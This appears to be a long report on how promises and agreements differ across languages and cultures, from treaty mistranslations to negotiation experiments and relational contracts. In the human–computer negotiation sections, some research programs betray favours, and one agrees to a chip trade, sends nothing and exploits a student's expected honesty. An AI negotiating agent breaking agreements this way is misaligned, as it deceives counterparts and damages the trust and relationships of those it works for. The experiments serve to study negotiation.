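The preparations for the summit are better evidence because they did not depend on what anyone said in the room. Sato had secretly sent a professor, Kei Wakaizumi, to negotiate with Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger. In September Kissinger gave Wakaizumi a paper with the American terms. The limits would last five years and cover all products, and imports could grow by 5% a year for synthetics and 1% for wool. Four days before the summit, Wakaizumi said by telephone that Sato accepted the figures in principle. Before Nixon and Sato's second day of talks, Kissinger sent Nixon a paper that the U.S. State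 Department has since published as *Briefing Paper Prepared for President Nixon*. It states that Sato "holds himself personally responsible" for achieving a comprehensive agreement. In a covering memorandum, Kissinger warned Nixon that the two sides had arranged the textile section in advance.

Sato did leave some things vague. He told Nixon he opposed "comprehensive" limits, and Ishii cannot establish from the telephone records how many details Sato had accepted. There may therefore have been a misunderstanding about what Sato had promised, but the records leave little doubt that he had promised something.

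Sato then hid the promise from his own government. When Kiichi Miyazawa, the trade minister, asked him in 1970 about rumours of a secret deal, Sato replied that there was no paper and that he had promised nothing specific, even orally. Miyazawa went to Washington offering one-year limits only on products that might harm American producers, and the talks collapsed. *Sato eyed secret talks to resolve U.S. textiles row* (The Japan Times, 2011) describes a document that shows Sato looking for "a way of sneaking off behind the scenes" to settle the matter with Kissinger. He apologised to Nixon in October 1970 and promised again. The two governments initialled an agreement a year later, on the last day of an American ultimatum.

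The trouble came mostly from Sato promising something abroad that he would not admit to at home, and a better translation would not have fixed that. The legend that an untranslatable phrase caused it may have survived because it implies that nobody broke his word. Kakuei Tanaka, Sato's successor, still believed in 1972 that Sato had used the phrase.

### An option in Amharic, an obligation in Italian

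A written treaty can contain different commitments in each of its languages. In May 1889 Italy made a treaty of friendship with Menelik II of Ethiopia at Wuchale (also spelled Wichalē or, in Italian, Uccialli). In the Italian text of Article 17, Menelik "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government for all his dealings with other powers. *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (1964) translates the Amharic text almost word for word as "it shall be possible for him to communicate" with Italy's assistance. An Amharic reader would have thought that Italy was offering to pass on the emperor's messages, while an Italian reader would have thought that Menelik had given up conducting his own foreign policy.

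Another clause gave the two texts equal authority on the grounds that they agreed perfectly, though that clause was itself shorter and less explicit in Amharic.

Historians disagree about who was to blame. *The Protectorate Paragraph* blames the Italian negotiator, Count Pietro Antonelli, who knew some Amharic and had worded the Italian draft himself. An 1883 Italian treaty with Menelik is important evidence because it used nearly the same Amharic formula for an offer to forward his business to Europe, which means the Italian wording had changed. *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (Giglio, 1964) is easier on Antonelli. According to Giglio, Menelik refused an obligation, the two men agreed on an option, and Antonelli left the old Italian wording in place because he gave more weight to their spoken agreement than to the written one. Giglio blames Francesco Crispi, the Italian prime minister,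 who notified the other powers of the article in October 1889 and used it to claim a protectorate.

On both accounts, Menelik never agreed to be bound. Antonelli's own later memorandum to him supports this. Menelik had asked whether he must use the Italian government out of friendship or obligation, and Antonelli recalled answering "friendship".

In December 1889 Menelik wrote directly to European rulers, and he learned from the German and British replies what Italy had told them. He protested to the Italian king in August 1890, but diplomacy failed, and in 1896 his army defeated the Italians at Adwa. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's full independence.

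### "Acknowledges" and *chengren*

The United States and the People's Republic of China established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. In the English text of their *Joint Communique* (1979), the American government "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. One can acknowledge a position without sharing it. The Chinese text uses *chengren* (承认), which Pearls and Irritations' *China, Taiwan and the US* translates as "recognises" and calls unambiguous. The Chinese text uses the same verb where the English text uses "recognises", in the statement that the United States recognises the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China.

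*Chengren* is stronger than "acknowledges", though the difference is not clear-cut. Australia's 1972 communiqué with China has the same mismatch between the English and Chinese texts, and Pearls and Irritations' *Translation and violence* lists "admits", "accepts" and "agrees" among the verb's meanings. Even in the Chinese text, the Americans *chengren* the Chinese position and do not state in their own voice that Taiwan belongs to China.

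In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the Chinese text used *renshi dao*, which is closer to "is aware of". According to the Taipei Times (2024), Premier Zhou Enlai had pointed out in 1971 that "acknowledge" and "recognize" differ in international law. Kissinger believed that the English text would prevail in any dispute, although how to resolve a conflict between two language versions is a separate legal question.

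The Americans had worked only from the English text. They chose "acknowledges" deliberately, but the Chinese verb *chengren* was not their choice, and they discovered it too late. In the memorandum *A translation problem in the Joint Communique*, Oksenberg (1979), a White House adviser on China, admits that they never saw the Chinese translation during the last hectic days of negotiation.

### Why only one of these led to war

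In both cases, one side signed without properly checking the other side's text, but what followed depended more on what the disputed words required. Article 17 applied whenever Menelik wrote to a foreign ruler, and he could not obey the Italian version and remain independent. The sentence about Taiwan did not require anyone to act on a particular day, and the United States could recognise Beijing while keeping unofficial ties with Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service's *China/Taiwan* notes that the United States did not explicitly state Taiwan's status in any of its three communiqués with China, the last in 1982.

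What each side knew also mattered. Washington and Beijing knew that they disagreed about Taiwan and chose words that let them leave the disagreement unresolved. Menelik thought that he and Italy agreed. He learned otherwise from other governments after Crispi had announced the Italian reading to them, and by then his silence would have looked like consent.

The wording was probably not decisive in either case. Italy already held territory on the Red Sea coast and wanted more, so it might have fought Menelik even without Article 17. War between the United States and China would have done both countries far more harm than Italy expected from its war. Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot show how much the texts contributed. The 1979 wording has lasted for almost 48 years without settling anything about Taiwan.

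### Is it wise to leave a disagreement in the text?

"Constructive ambiguity" is diplomats' term for leaving wording open on purpose so that parties who disagree can accept the same text. The parties can then stop fighting or open embassies before they have settled everything, and no leader has to announce a defeat. If a disputed issue matters less in ten years, they may never have to settle it.

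A famous example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously after the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The English text calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text says *des territoires occupés*, which readers can take to mean all of them. Sodekawa's *Possible Truths Inside Mistranslations* suggests that the mismatch may have been intentional, so that both Israel and the Arab states could agree. The mismatch helped to produce a resolution, but people have argued ever since about how much land the withdrawal covers.

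A vague clause can cause trouble when somebody has to carry it out. The Belfast Agreement of 1998, which largely ended thirty years of violence in Northern Ireland, committed the parties to use "any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. Many unionists thought this meant that the Irish Republican Army had to start disarming before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could join the government. Sinn Féin pointed out that the text contained no such condition. The new government took office in December 1999, and Britain suspended it about ten weeks later because of this dispute. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005.

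Critics of constructive ambiguity can point to the years without a working government. Its defenders can reply that the peace mostly held through those years, and that a precise clause on weapons might have prevented any agreement.

A higher failure rate among vague peace agreements would not show that vagueness causes failure. Negotiators are vague about the things that divide them most, so vague agreements could fail more often even if the vagueness helped, just as patients in intensive care die more often than other patients. Researchers would also have to count the negotiations that collapsed because somebody insisted on clarity, and these leave no agreement to study. A fairer test would compare about equally contentious clauses within agreements to see whether the vague ones caused more trouble once they fell due.

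For now, the date on which a clause falls due is a reasonable guide to whether it can be left vague. If a supplier and a buyer leave it unclear whether "we will do our best to deliver by the 30th" is a promise, they will argue about it on the 31st, when the production line has stopped. If they are settling a quarrel over last year's late delivery, they may never need to agree on whose fault it was. "Both sides regret the delay" could be the right wording, and an AI mediator that changed it to "the supplier accepts responsibility for the delay" might lose them the settlement. The mediator should behave differently if only one side has noticed that a sentence has two meanings, because the other side, like Menelik, has not agreed to leave anything open.

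## Do people from different cultures keep promises and build trust differently?

Even when a buyer and a supplier agree on what a promise means, the buyer still has to judge whether the supplier will keep it. People often base that judgement partly on where the other person comes from. Experiments give little support for this, because most were run in only one country, and the few that compared countries found differences that changed with the situation.

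### Promises that cost nothing to break

A supplier that breaks a promise may lose a customer or end up in court, so delivering on time does not show how much the promise itself mattered. To find out, experimenters remove the penalties. In *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, Woike and Kanngiesser (2019) let American online workers take either 5 cents or 15 cents with a promise to give 5 back at the end of a survey. Anyone who planned to keep all 15 cents had a good reason to promise. At the end, the researchers reminded the workers who had promised and told them that nothing bad would happen whatever they did.

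Of the workers who had typed "I promise", 95% paid. Among other workers who had taken 15 cents and could choose whether to return any, 33% paid back at least 5 cents. Some dishonest workers may have avoided promising, since 84% took the larger sum when they had to promise, compared with 94% when they did not. Even if everyone deterred by the promise would have broken it, about 85% would still have paid.

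Across three studies with 4,453 participants, between 61% and 98% of promisors kept their word, depending on the version. When the sum rose to $2, with $1 to return, 89% of workers who had understood the task still paid. Other participants, who were paid for accurate guesses, expected only 58% of those who had typed the promise to keep it. But they guessed that 30% of workers who had promised nothing would pay, close to the actual 33%. An AI negotiator that adopted these expectations would trust promises too little, at least among people like these participants.

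*Promises on the go* (Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike, 2023) reports a similar test outside a German university cafeteria. Students could take €1, or take €4 and promise to leave €2 in an envelope at the exit, where nobody could tell who had paid. Of those who promised, 63% returned at least €2, compared with 22% of students who took the €4 without promising. The difference from the American results does not mean that Germans are less reliable, because the Germans had to remember an envelope after lunch and give up the price of half a meal, while the Americans typed a number into a box.

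In a second experiment, students received €3 and a stamp for posting a card within a week. Some ticked a box beginning "I promise that I will", and others ticked one beginning "I will". In the first group, 54% returned the card on time, compared with 52% in the second. With about 90 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, but a large one is unlikely. Online, however, only 74% of the American workers repaid when the researchers asked them to without mentioning a promise. The German result fits the view that people can bind themselves without the word "promise", so a negotiator should not assume that a counterpart who never uses it is uncommitted.

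### Why people keep promises that nobody can check

People might keep their word because they have absorbed a norm of doing so, or because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?*, tried to separate these motives among 60 students in Nanjing. They used a trust game, in which one player starts with 100 tokens and sends some to another. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. In some rounds, the second player first promised to return a certain share. The first player saw this promise in one version of the game but not in another.

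Students returned more after promising, even when the other player never saw the promise. Letting the other player see it made no significant difference. This supports the norm explanation, but everyone played the versions in the same order, so practice may have contributed.

Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that disagree. In one, a promise increased returns only if the partner received it. In the other, Ismayilov and Potters intercepted half of the messages. Among people whose messages were intercepted, 35% of those who had made a promise cooperated, compared with 14% of those who had not. But when the researchers repeated the game without allowing promises, people cooperated just as much overall. They concluded that trustworthy people had been more likely to promise, and that promising had not made them more trustworthy.

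Promises probably both reveal who is trustworthy and change how people behave. If they mostly reveal who is trustworthy, a promise that a supplier volunteers is good evidence, but one that a buyer's agent demands from every supplier as a formality is nearly worthless. The envelope and survey experiments suggest that promises also change behaviour, because nearly everyone in them had a financial reason to promise, and those who did still repaid far more often.

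### Children in Pune and Berlin

In 2019 a team used the same procedure with children in Pune, India, and in Berlin so that it could compare the two places. The 406 children were aged 7 to 12, and most came from middle-class families. The 198 children in Pune attended one school, and the 208 in Berlin attended seven.

Each child had a box containing 16 dice in a four-by-four grid. The child silently chose a position in the grid, shook the box, and reported the number on the die that landed there. Nobody else knew the position, so a child whose chosen die showed a two could report the six next to it. Over 15 rounds, honest children would report a total of 52.5 dots on average, and a child who always claimed a six would report 90. The researchers could measure how far a group's average total exceeded 52.5, but they could not prove that any particular child had cheated.

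The dots earned points, which the children later exchanged for pencils, erasers and rulers. The children could choose to earn one or two points per dot. In the promise group, anyone who wanted two points had to promise to tell the truth in every round, while the control group could choose two points without promising. At least 90% of each group chose two points, so having to promise deterred very few children.

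Without a promise, the children in Pune over-reported by 19.6 dots on average and those in Berlin by 9.5. After a promise, the averages were 12.2 in Pune and 9.3 in Berlin. The promise reduced cheating by 0.68 standard deviations in Pune, a fairly large effect, and by 0.02 in Berlin, which is practically nothing.

The researchers suggest that promises can reduce cheating only to a certain level, and that the Berlin children were already near that level. The differences between age groups fit this explanation. Without a promise, older children in both cities cheated less than younger ones, and promises seemed to reduce cheating more among the younger ones. German children probably don't ignore promises, either, since three-year-olds in Germany have kept theirs in other experiments.

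But cheating leveled off well above zero. Berlin children who had promised to tell the truth still claimed about nine dots too many, and the threshold explanation does not account for this. Some children may have thought switching to a better die was part of the game. A better test would be to offer the Berlin children larger prizes, so that they cheated more, and then check whether a promise reduced the cheating. The researchers propose this but worry about rewarding children for dishonesty.

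Without a promise, the Berlin children cheated less than the Pune children, but promises reduced cheating more among the Pune children and removed about 70% of the difference between the groups. The results therefore don't support ranking one culture above the other. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Berlin child would over-report less than a randomly chosen Pune child about 75% of the time without promises, but only 58% of the time with them.

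One school also cannot represent Pune, let alone India, and over-reporting varied even among the seven Berlin schools. The experimenters in Pune spoke English, occasionally translating a word into Hindi or Marathi. The children might have treated a promise in either language differently.

The team knew of no earlier cross-cultural study that measured promise keeping through behaviour. Later in 2023, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reported seven studies with 7,566 people in three countries, but they addressed a different question. Earlier experiments had suggested that people lie more when they feel committed to a partner who benefits from the lie. The new studies found almost no such effect (0.04 standard deviations), though oaths of honesty did reduce lying. Commitment to a partner had a stronger effect in the one study that focused on Mexicans. This might reflect something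 about Mexico, but it could also be due to chance or an unusual sample. A cultural difference found in only one study needs at least as much caution as the earlier finding about commitment, which had support from previous studies but nearly disappeared in a large replication.

### Dignity, face and honour

Researchers who study negotiation have looked for deeper reasons why groups might differ. Many now use a framework by the psychologists Angela Leung and Dov Cohen, which sorts cultures by what gives people their sense of worth:

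- In a dignity culture, people judge themselves by their own standards and goals, so others cannot easily take their worth away. They choose their obligations, and once they have met one they are free to take on another. Effective courts enforce contracts.
- In a face culture, worth depends on whether others think a person is fulfilling the duties of a stable role, such as son or deputy manager. These duties are ongoing, and society assigns them.
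- In an honour culture, worth depends both on a person's own judgement and on a reputation that others can attack, so people have more reason to defend it.

If the framework is right, suppliers could differ in what they think they still owe a buyer after a delivery. One might consider the relationship finished until the next order, while another might think its role as the buyer's supplier obliges it to help with an emergency the following week. This is a hypothesis about promises that still needs testing.

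*Dignity, face, and honor cultures* (Aslani, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2016) tested what the framework implies for bargaining. The study compared negotiators in the United States, China and Qatar, as examples of dignity, face and honour cultures respectively. Each person negotiated a new business relationship face to face with someone from their own country. The Chinese and Qatari negotiators relied more on competitive strategies than the Americans did.

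The Chinese result may surprise readers who expect concern for face to make people accommodating. Aslani and colleagues point out that experiments keep finding competitive bargaining in East Asia, although theories about the region stress harmony. The theories and the experiments could both be right if people save their cooperation for established relationships, since this task involved a new one. The experiment tested only bargaining, and someone who bargains hard over a price will not necessarily break the deal afterwards.

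Aslani and colleagues acknowledge that people vary within every nation and every type of culture. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring people's norms directly, and *A Measurement Model for Dignity, Face, and Honor Cultural Norms* (Yao, Ramirez-Marin and colleagues, 2017) provides a way to do so. But a negotiator can rarely give its counterpart a questionnaire. Without one, it can only guess the counterpart's type of culture from their country, and a national average may not fit that counterpart.

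Results from negotiations within one culture may not apply to negotiations between two. *Strategic Adaptation in Intercultural Negotiation* (Ramirez-Marin, Brett and colleagues, 2015) compared Spaniards, as members of an honour culture, with Americans. American pairs created more value than Spanish pairs. In mixed pairs, the Spaniards did better than the Americans, though the pairs created less value in total. People in mixed pairs adapted strongly to each other's tactics. The mixed negotiations were in Spanish, which may have helped the Spaniards regardless of their views on honour.

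### Trust and the exchange of information

Suppose a buyer of machine parts cares most about the delivery date and the supplier cares most about the price. Both gain if the buyer pays a little more for faster delivery. Negotiation researchers call the total value a deal creates for both sides its joint gains. To find a deal like this, the two sides have to learn each other's priorities, but if the buyer admits that it urgently needs the parts by the 30th, the supplier may charge more. The admission is less risky when the buyer has good reason to trust the supplier.

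Research by Gunia and colleagues, including *Paying a Price* (2011), compared trust in India and the United States. According to *Saying YES! The Cross-cultural Complexities of Favors and Trust in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2015), this research found that Indian negotiators may be slow to trust other people and prefer to trust institutions. Gunia and colleagues also linked low trust to lower joint gains.

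Negotiators can also reveal their priorities without stating them. A supplier that keeps lowering its price but never moves the delivery date has shown that the date matters. *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) cites Adair and Brett's (2004) finding that American negotiators reached higher joint gains when they shared information directly, whereas the Japanese negotiated more efficiently when they shared it indirectly. If so, a buyer's agent that counts only direct answers may conclude that a Japanese supplier is hiding priorities it has been showing through its offers.

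Low trust need not prevent a good deal either. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2020) combined earlier studies and found that negotiators who often made offers covering several issues reached higher joint gains, even after accounting for how much information they shared. A buyer could offer $10 a part for delivery in six weeks or $11 for delivery in three, and learn the supplier's priorities from its choice. Neither side has to state its priorities outright, so an AI negotiator can use this method without first deciding whether the supplier comes from a high-trust culture.

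### Favours from a software negotiator

Mell and colleagues tested whether the difference in trust between Indians and Americans also appears when the other party is a computer program. They recruited 269 Americans and 146 Indians through the same online labour market. Each person played five rounds of a game in which players trade coloured chips to move across a board. In the first four rounds the program made a single offer, which the person could accept or refuse. In the last round the person made the offer.

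The program sometimes asked the person to accept a bad deal as a favour and said, "I'll really owe you one." In one version it returned the favour in the next round, and in another it betrayed the person by asking for more. Two other versions made the same good or bad offers without mentioning favours.

Indians trusted the program more than Americans did, although the researchers had predicted the opposite from the earlier work. The difference was modest, at 0.38 standard deviations, which means a random Indian participant would report more trust than a random American about 61% of the time. But Indians' final offers had less joint value, by 0.53 standard deviations, so in this game more trust did not go with higher joint gains.

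Mell and colleagues suggest that Indians may trust automated systems more than they trust individual people. This is plausible, but the earlier research also used different participants and tasks. Online workers in India are not typical of Indians generally, and the researchers had collected the American data for a previous study. Still, a program built on the assumption that Indians trust less would have been wrong about the average as well as about many individuals.

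Indians also accepted more offers, including ones that left them worse off than refusing would have. Americans accepted fewer offers from the program that broke its word than from the one that only made greedy offers, but among Indians the difference was not significant. The broken promise still lowered Indians' ratings of the program's trustworthiness and fairness. A company that judged its negotiating software by how many offers people accepted would think that its Indian suppliers did not mind broken promises, and might find out otherwise only when they stopped bidding for its orders.

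### Deals that either side can break

Gal and colleagues used a version of the chip game to measure how well people kept agreements they were free to break. Two players first agreed on a trade, then each secretly chose how many of the promised chips to send. The 209 participants were students in Lebanon and the United States, and each played one game. They thought they were playing another person, but the opponent was a program that kept its first agreement in full and then adapted to how reliable the student was.

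The students in Lebanon delivered 92% of the benefit they had promised, and those in the United States delivered 65%. The Americans also made more generous opening offers, before the program had done anything. The researchers suggest that the Americans could offer more because they did not plan to send everything they promised.

A student's position in the game mattered as much as their country. Americans who already had enough chips to finish delivered 78% of what they promised, while those who needed chips from the program delivered 51%. The researchers had assigned these positions at random. The gap between the two countries was also 27 percentage points.

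In *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012) then tested a less honest program on 157 students in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. The table gives the average share of the promised benefit that each side delivered in the two experiments.

| Country | Students (Gal and colleagues) | Program (Gal and colleagues) | Students (Haim and colleagues) | Program (Haim and colleagues) |
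|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 92% | 98% | 69% | 39% |
| United States | 65% | 62% | 60% | 19% |
| Israel | not tested | not tested | 50% | 38% |

The gap between Lebanon and the United States fell from 27 points to 9 when the program became less reliable. The first program had copied the students' behaviour, so it probably widened the original gap. If a few early American players held back chips, the program held back its own, which gave them a reason to hold back more. Two groups with slightly different habits could therefore end up with very different averages, which partly measure how the program treated each group.

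The evidence is also limited because all the participants were students and, in the first experiment, everyone received a fixed payment regardless of score. Calling each group a culture also hides a lot of variety. The American sample in that experiment was 45% white, 21% African or African American and 20% Asian or Asian American, and the Lebanese sample was 68% Christian and 31% Muslim.

Country data did help the second program. It had learned from previous games how people in each country tended to behave, and it outscored its human opponents in all three countries. In one game in Lebanon, it agreed to trade for the chips it needed but sent nothing in return, because it expected Lebanese players to keep their word. The student sent the promised chips, and the program reached its goal. Each student played the program only once, so it never had to deal with anyone it had cheated. A company's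 purchasing agent would have to deal with suppliers it had cheated, and the company would bear the consequences.

Some evidence also suggests that a country average can improve predictions. In *Learning Human Negotiation Behavior Across Cultures*, Haim, Gal and colleagues trained models to predict what players would do. Models trained on data from one country generally did as well as or better than models trained on data from all three. Country may therefore be useful for a first guess about a stranger, provided the negotiator gives it little weight and replaces it quickly.

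Suppose a buyer's agent starts with either the Lebanese figure (92%) or the American figure (65%) from the first experiment and gives it as much weight as two past deals. After the supplier keeps five agreements in full, the agent's estimate would be 98% if it started from the Lebanese figure and 90% if it started from the American one. The supplier's own record would have removed most of the difference, and a few more deals would make the starting figure almost irrelevant.

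## When does an agreement owe more than its words say?

A supplier's record of keeping agreements helps a buyer only if the two agree on what counts as keeping one. Suppose a buyer signs for 1,000 brackets and needs only 600. Under the written contract, the supplier can insist that the buyer take the other 400. In many trades, however, the supplier would let the buyer cancel those 400 and charge only for the steel already cut for them, and a buyer billed for all 1,000 would feel cheated. Unstated obligations like this one make up an implicit contract, which here contradicts the written one.

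### Orders that nobody calls contracts

Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, nearly all in Wisconsin. Under American law, a buyer that cancelled an order had to pay the seller's expenses and lost profit. All ten purchasing agents he asked about this expected to cancel freely and to pay only for major costs such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept such cancellations. One lawyer stopped calling cancellations breaches of contract because his clients objected. They thought they had placed "an order" and that a buyer may cancel one.

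Often there were no agreed written terms to consult. The buyer sent a form with its conditions on the back, the seller replied with a form carrying different ones, and a clerk filed both without reading them. A large packaging manufacturer checked its orders for five days in each of four years and found that between 59.5% and 75% of them, depending on the year, had no agreed terms or formed no contract at all. Buyers and sellers nearly always agreed on the goods and the price, but much less often on what would happen if something went wrong.

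When something went wrong, businesspeople telephoned each other. One purchasing agent explained that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and both firms had reputations to protect. They brought in lawyers mostly when there was no longer a relationship to protect. Macaulay thought the contract case that businesses most often fought through to the appeal courts was a dealer's suit against a manufacturer that had ended the dealer's franchise.

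His sample was small and included many machinery makers, and he warned that it might be badly biased. About half a century later, Hadfield and Bozovic, in *Scaffolding*, put similar questions to 30 Californian businesses. Twelve small firms that did not consider themselves innovative gave much the same answers. The other 18 described relationships that mattered for innovation, such as developing a product with another company. They wrote detailed contracts and cited them constantly, although, like the other firms, they did not expect to sue. Hadfield and Bozovic suggest that parties to a new kind of project have no customs for judging what counts as a breach, so they use the contract for that.

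Customs vary from trade to trade. The Californian bag maker said that a customer who orders the wrong shopping bags has to take them. But in clothing, a manufacturer that failed to double-check a mistaken order bears the whole loss. A buyer's agent that knew only that its counterpart was American could not tell who would pay for a mistaken order.

Attitudes toward contracts differed even within the firms Macaulay studied. Sales departments disliked them because they got in the way of sales, while financial controllers wanted more of them. An AI negotiator that has learned a supplier's habits from its sales manager may therefore fail to predict how the finance department will act.

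### Why future trade can enforce a term nobody wrote down

Economists call an agreement relational when no court enforces it and the parties keep it because they want to go on trading. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a paper on the market for academic research assistants, gives the usual condition, which comes from work by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy. The agreement holds as long as the discounted value of the future relationship is greater than the short-term temptation to break it. In the simplest case, a supplier keeps an unwritten promise if

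*g* < *s* × *d* / (1 − *d*)

where *g* is what it would gain by breaking the promise now, *s* is how much more it earns from each of this buyer's orders than it could earn elsewhere, and *d* is the chance that there will be another order after each one. (A patient supplier can ignore interest.)

Suppose the supplier makes an extra $5,000 on each monthly order, and each month there is a 90% chance that the trade continues. It can expect nine more orders, worth $45,000. During a shortage, another customer offers it $30,000 extra for parts that it has informally promised to keep for the buyer. The supplier should refuse that offer but accept one of $60,000. If the chance of another order falls to 80%, the expected future orders are worth only $20,000, so it should accept the $30,000 as well.

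The supplier may therefore break a promise it would have kept a month earlier, only because it has heard that the buyer is closing a factory and not because its honesty or culture has changed. A buyer can also cause this by accident. If it hands its purchasing to software that reopens the bidding every month, and the supplier has an even chance each time of losing the account for good, the nine expected orders become one. The software may get lower prices, but the supplier will have much less reason to set aside parts for the buyer in a shortage, and the price comparison won't show that loss.

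The same arithmetic limits what a buyer can credibly promise. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes the economist Jonathan Levin's result that the discounted future surplus caps any discretionary bonus. If future trade with the supplier is worth $45,000 to the buyer, the supplier should not count on an unwritten bonus of $100,000, whatever the buyer says.

In theory, the arrangement fails if both sides know which order will be the last. If trade stops in December, nothing enforces a promise about December. Neither side can then lose anything in December by cheating in November, so nothing enforces November's promise either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Real people are less ruthless than this. For example, the workers who repaid money after typing "I promise" had no future trade with the researchers. The condition identifies promises that even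 a selfish supplier would keep, but many suppliers will keep others.

### Kenyan roses in a bad January

Kenya's rose trade offers a way to measure what a relationship is worth, which is hard to do. In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) studied four years of customs records and surveyed 74 producers. Courts are little use to exporters who sell directly to foreign wholesalers, because the roses rot before a court can check whether they arrived wilted. Only 32 of the 74 producers had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts specified volumes, quality or delivery dates.

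Exporters can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices change constantly, while most direct buyers pay the same price all year. Suppose a buyer pays 10 cents a rose on a day when the auction pays 15. An exporter who still sends the buyer 20,000 roses gives up $1,000, so keeping the relationship must be worth at least that much to the exporter. Macchiavello and Morjaria used such choices to estimate a minimum value for each relationship. These values increased with the relationship's age, and the evidence suggested that a relationship's value limited how much the two sides traded, as the theory predicts.

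In January 2008, violence broke out in parts of Kenya after a disputed election. Producers in the affected regions reported that, on average, half their workers were missing, compared with 1% elsewhere. They could not supply every buyer. Deliveries were highest in relationships of medium age and lower in new and very old ones. If only the value of future trade mattered, producers should have put their oldest relationships first.

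Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by what a buyer would have learned from a delivery. A new relationship was not yet worth the expense of hiring guards and housing frightened workers. An exporter that had dealt with a buyer for a moderate time could still prove its reliability by delivering. A buyer that had dealt with the exporter for a very long time already knew it was reliable, so one missed shipment in a crisis would not change the buyer's mind. If that is right, a buyer's agent should interpret a late delivery from a supplier of 20 years differently from one from a supplier of two years, because the longtime supplier may be relying on the buyer to understand.

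### Kawashima, Haley and the missing lawsuits

Business travellers often hear that Westerners see a signed contract as the end of the bargaining, while East Asians see it as the start of a relationship. The best-known scholarly version of this claim comes from the Japanese legal sociologist Takeyoshi Kawashima. According to *Taking Kawashima Seriously*, his 1963 article on disputes in Japan introduced foreign readers to a country that had industrialised rapidly with very few lawyers and lawsuits. Readers took him to attribute this scarcity to a traditional legal consciousness in which lawsuits were immoral and threatened social harmony. Similarly, he thought Japanese parties to a contract expected to adjust its terms as events required, and he pointed to the clauses in which they promised to discuss any dispute in good faith.

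Macaulay published his interviews with Wisconsin purchasing agents in the same year. The agents settled disputes by telephone, cancelled orders they had signed and thought it indecent to run to a lawyer. Their attitude matched what Kawashima described as Japanese contract consciousness, so it was not unique to Japan.

In 1978 the American legal scholar John Haley replied in "The Myth of the Reluctant Litigant" that Japan had few judges and lawyers, its courts were slow, and winning a case often achieved little. People would avoid such a system whatever they thought of lawsuits. Haley also pointed out that the Japanese had sued more often before the Second World War than after it. If a fading tradition had been holding them back, lawsuits should have become more common.

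Later events supported his argument. Civil lawsuits in Japan rose quickly in the 1990s. In *The Unreluctant Litigant*, Ginsburg and Hoetker (2006) studied data from individual prefectures and attributed the increase mainly to procedural reforms, more lawyers and the economic slowdown after the bubble burst. Deep attitudes to harmony could hardly have changed that fast. *The Effects of Liberalization*, which also compares prefectures, found that foreign firms had a small but significant effect on litigation. Those firms may have had a different attitude to going to court, or just fewer old relationships to lose.

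Haley's argument is convincing about lawsuits but does not settle what Japanese firms think a contract requires. A firm might rarely sue because it is happy to adjust the terms, or because a judgment would take years, even though it considers every clause strictly binding. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to ask similar firms in several countries how they would respond to a change such as a 20% rise in the price of steel, and then watch what they did.

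### Guanxi

There is a similar argument about *guanxi*, the Chinese word for personal ties that carry obligations. The tie may come from family, school, a home town or years of working together. Someone who receives a favour through it owes one in return, though not necessarily soon or of the same kind. A person who repays at once may seem to want to end the connection. The obligation is usually between the people, not their firms, so if a sales manager moves to a competitor, the customers' goodwill may move too.

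The management researchers Katherine Xin and Jone Pearce interviewed executives in China in the 1990s, when the law gave private companies little protection. Executives of private companies considered their connections more important, and depended on them more for protection, than executives of state-owned and collective firms did. They also gave more gifts without getting anything back. Weak legal protection can explain these differences, although people who start private companies may also differ from state managers in other ways. Chinese culture in general cannot explain them, because all the executives worked in China.

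Guanxi has features that the simple formula leaves out, such as the sense that refusing a cousin is shameful. But the salesmen Macaulay studied also took purchasing agents to dinner and gave them Christmas presents, hoping for orders. An AI negotiator with a Chinese counterpart should not assume that guanxi governs the deal, but it can ask who introduced the two firms and what each has done for the other. Friendly messages from the AI cannot create guanxi for its principal.

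### What happens after a supplier breaks an unwritten expectation?

If Chinese buyers care more about the relationship behind a contract, they might be angrier when a supplier violates its unspoken terms, or they might forgive the supplier to save the relationship. *Supply Chain Psychological Contract Breach* (Eckerd, Boyer and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments with 158 people in China and 125 in the United States. A psychological contract is what one party believes the other owes it, written or not. Participants made decisions in a supply relationship in which the partner's breach disrupted supplies, then rated how much they trusted that partner and whether they would work with it again.

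After the breach, the Americans reported less trust than the Chinese did and less willingness to do business with the partner again. The two groups also behaved differently, but only at first. This fits the forgiving version of the theory, but it would fit equally well if the Chinese participants had expected less of the partner and so felt less let down. The result gives a supplier reason to apologise promptly to all customers, but little reason to rely on Chinese customers' patience.

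A comparison of three countries shows why comparing only two can mislead. Lee, Ribbink and Eckerd ran experiments in Canada, China and South Korea for *Effectiveness of Bonus and Penalty Incentive Contracts in Supply Chain Exchanges* (2018). A buyer offered a supplier from a similar culture a fixed fee for a stated level of effort, with either a bonus for reaching it or a fine for falling short. The supplier could refuse, or accept and then choose how hard to work. A third party could verify the effort only some of the time.

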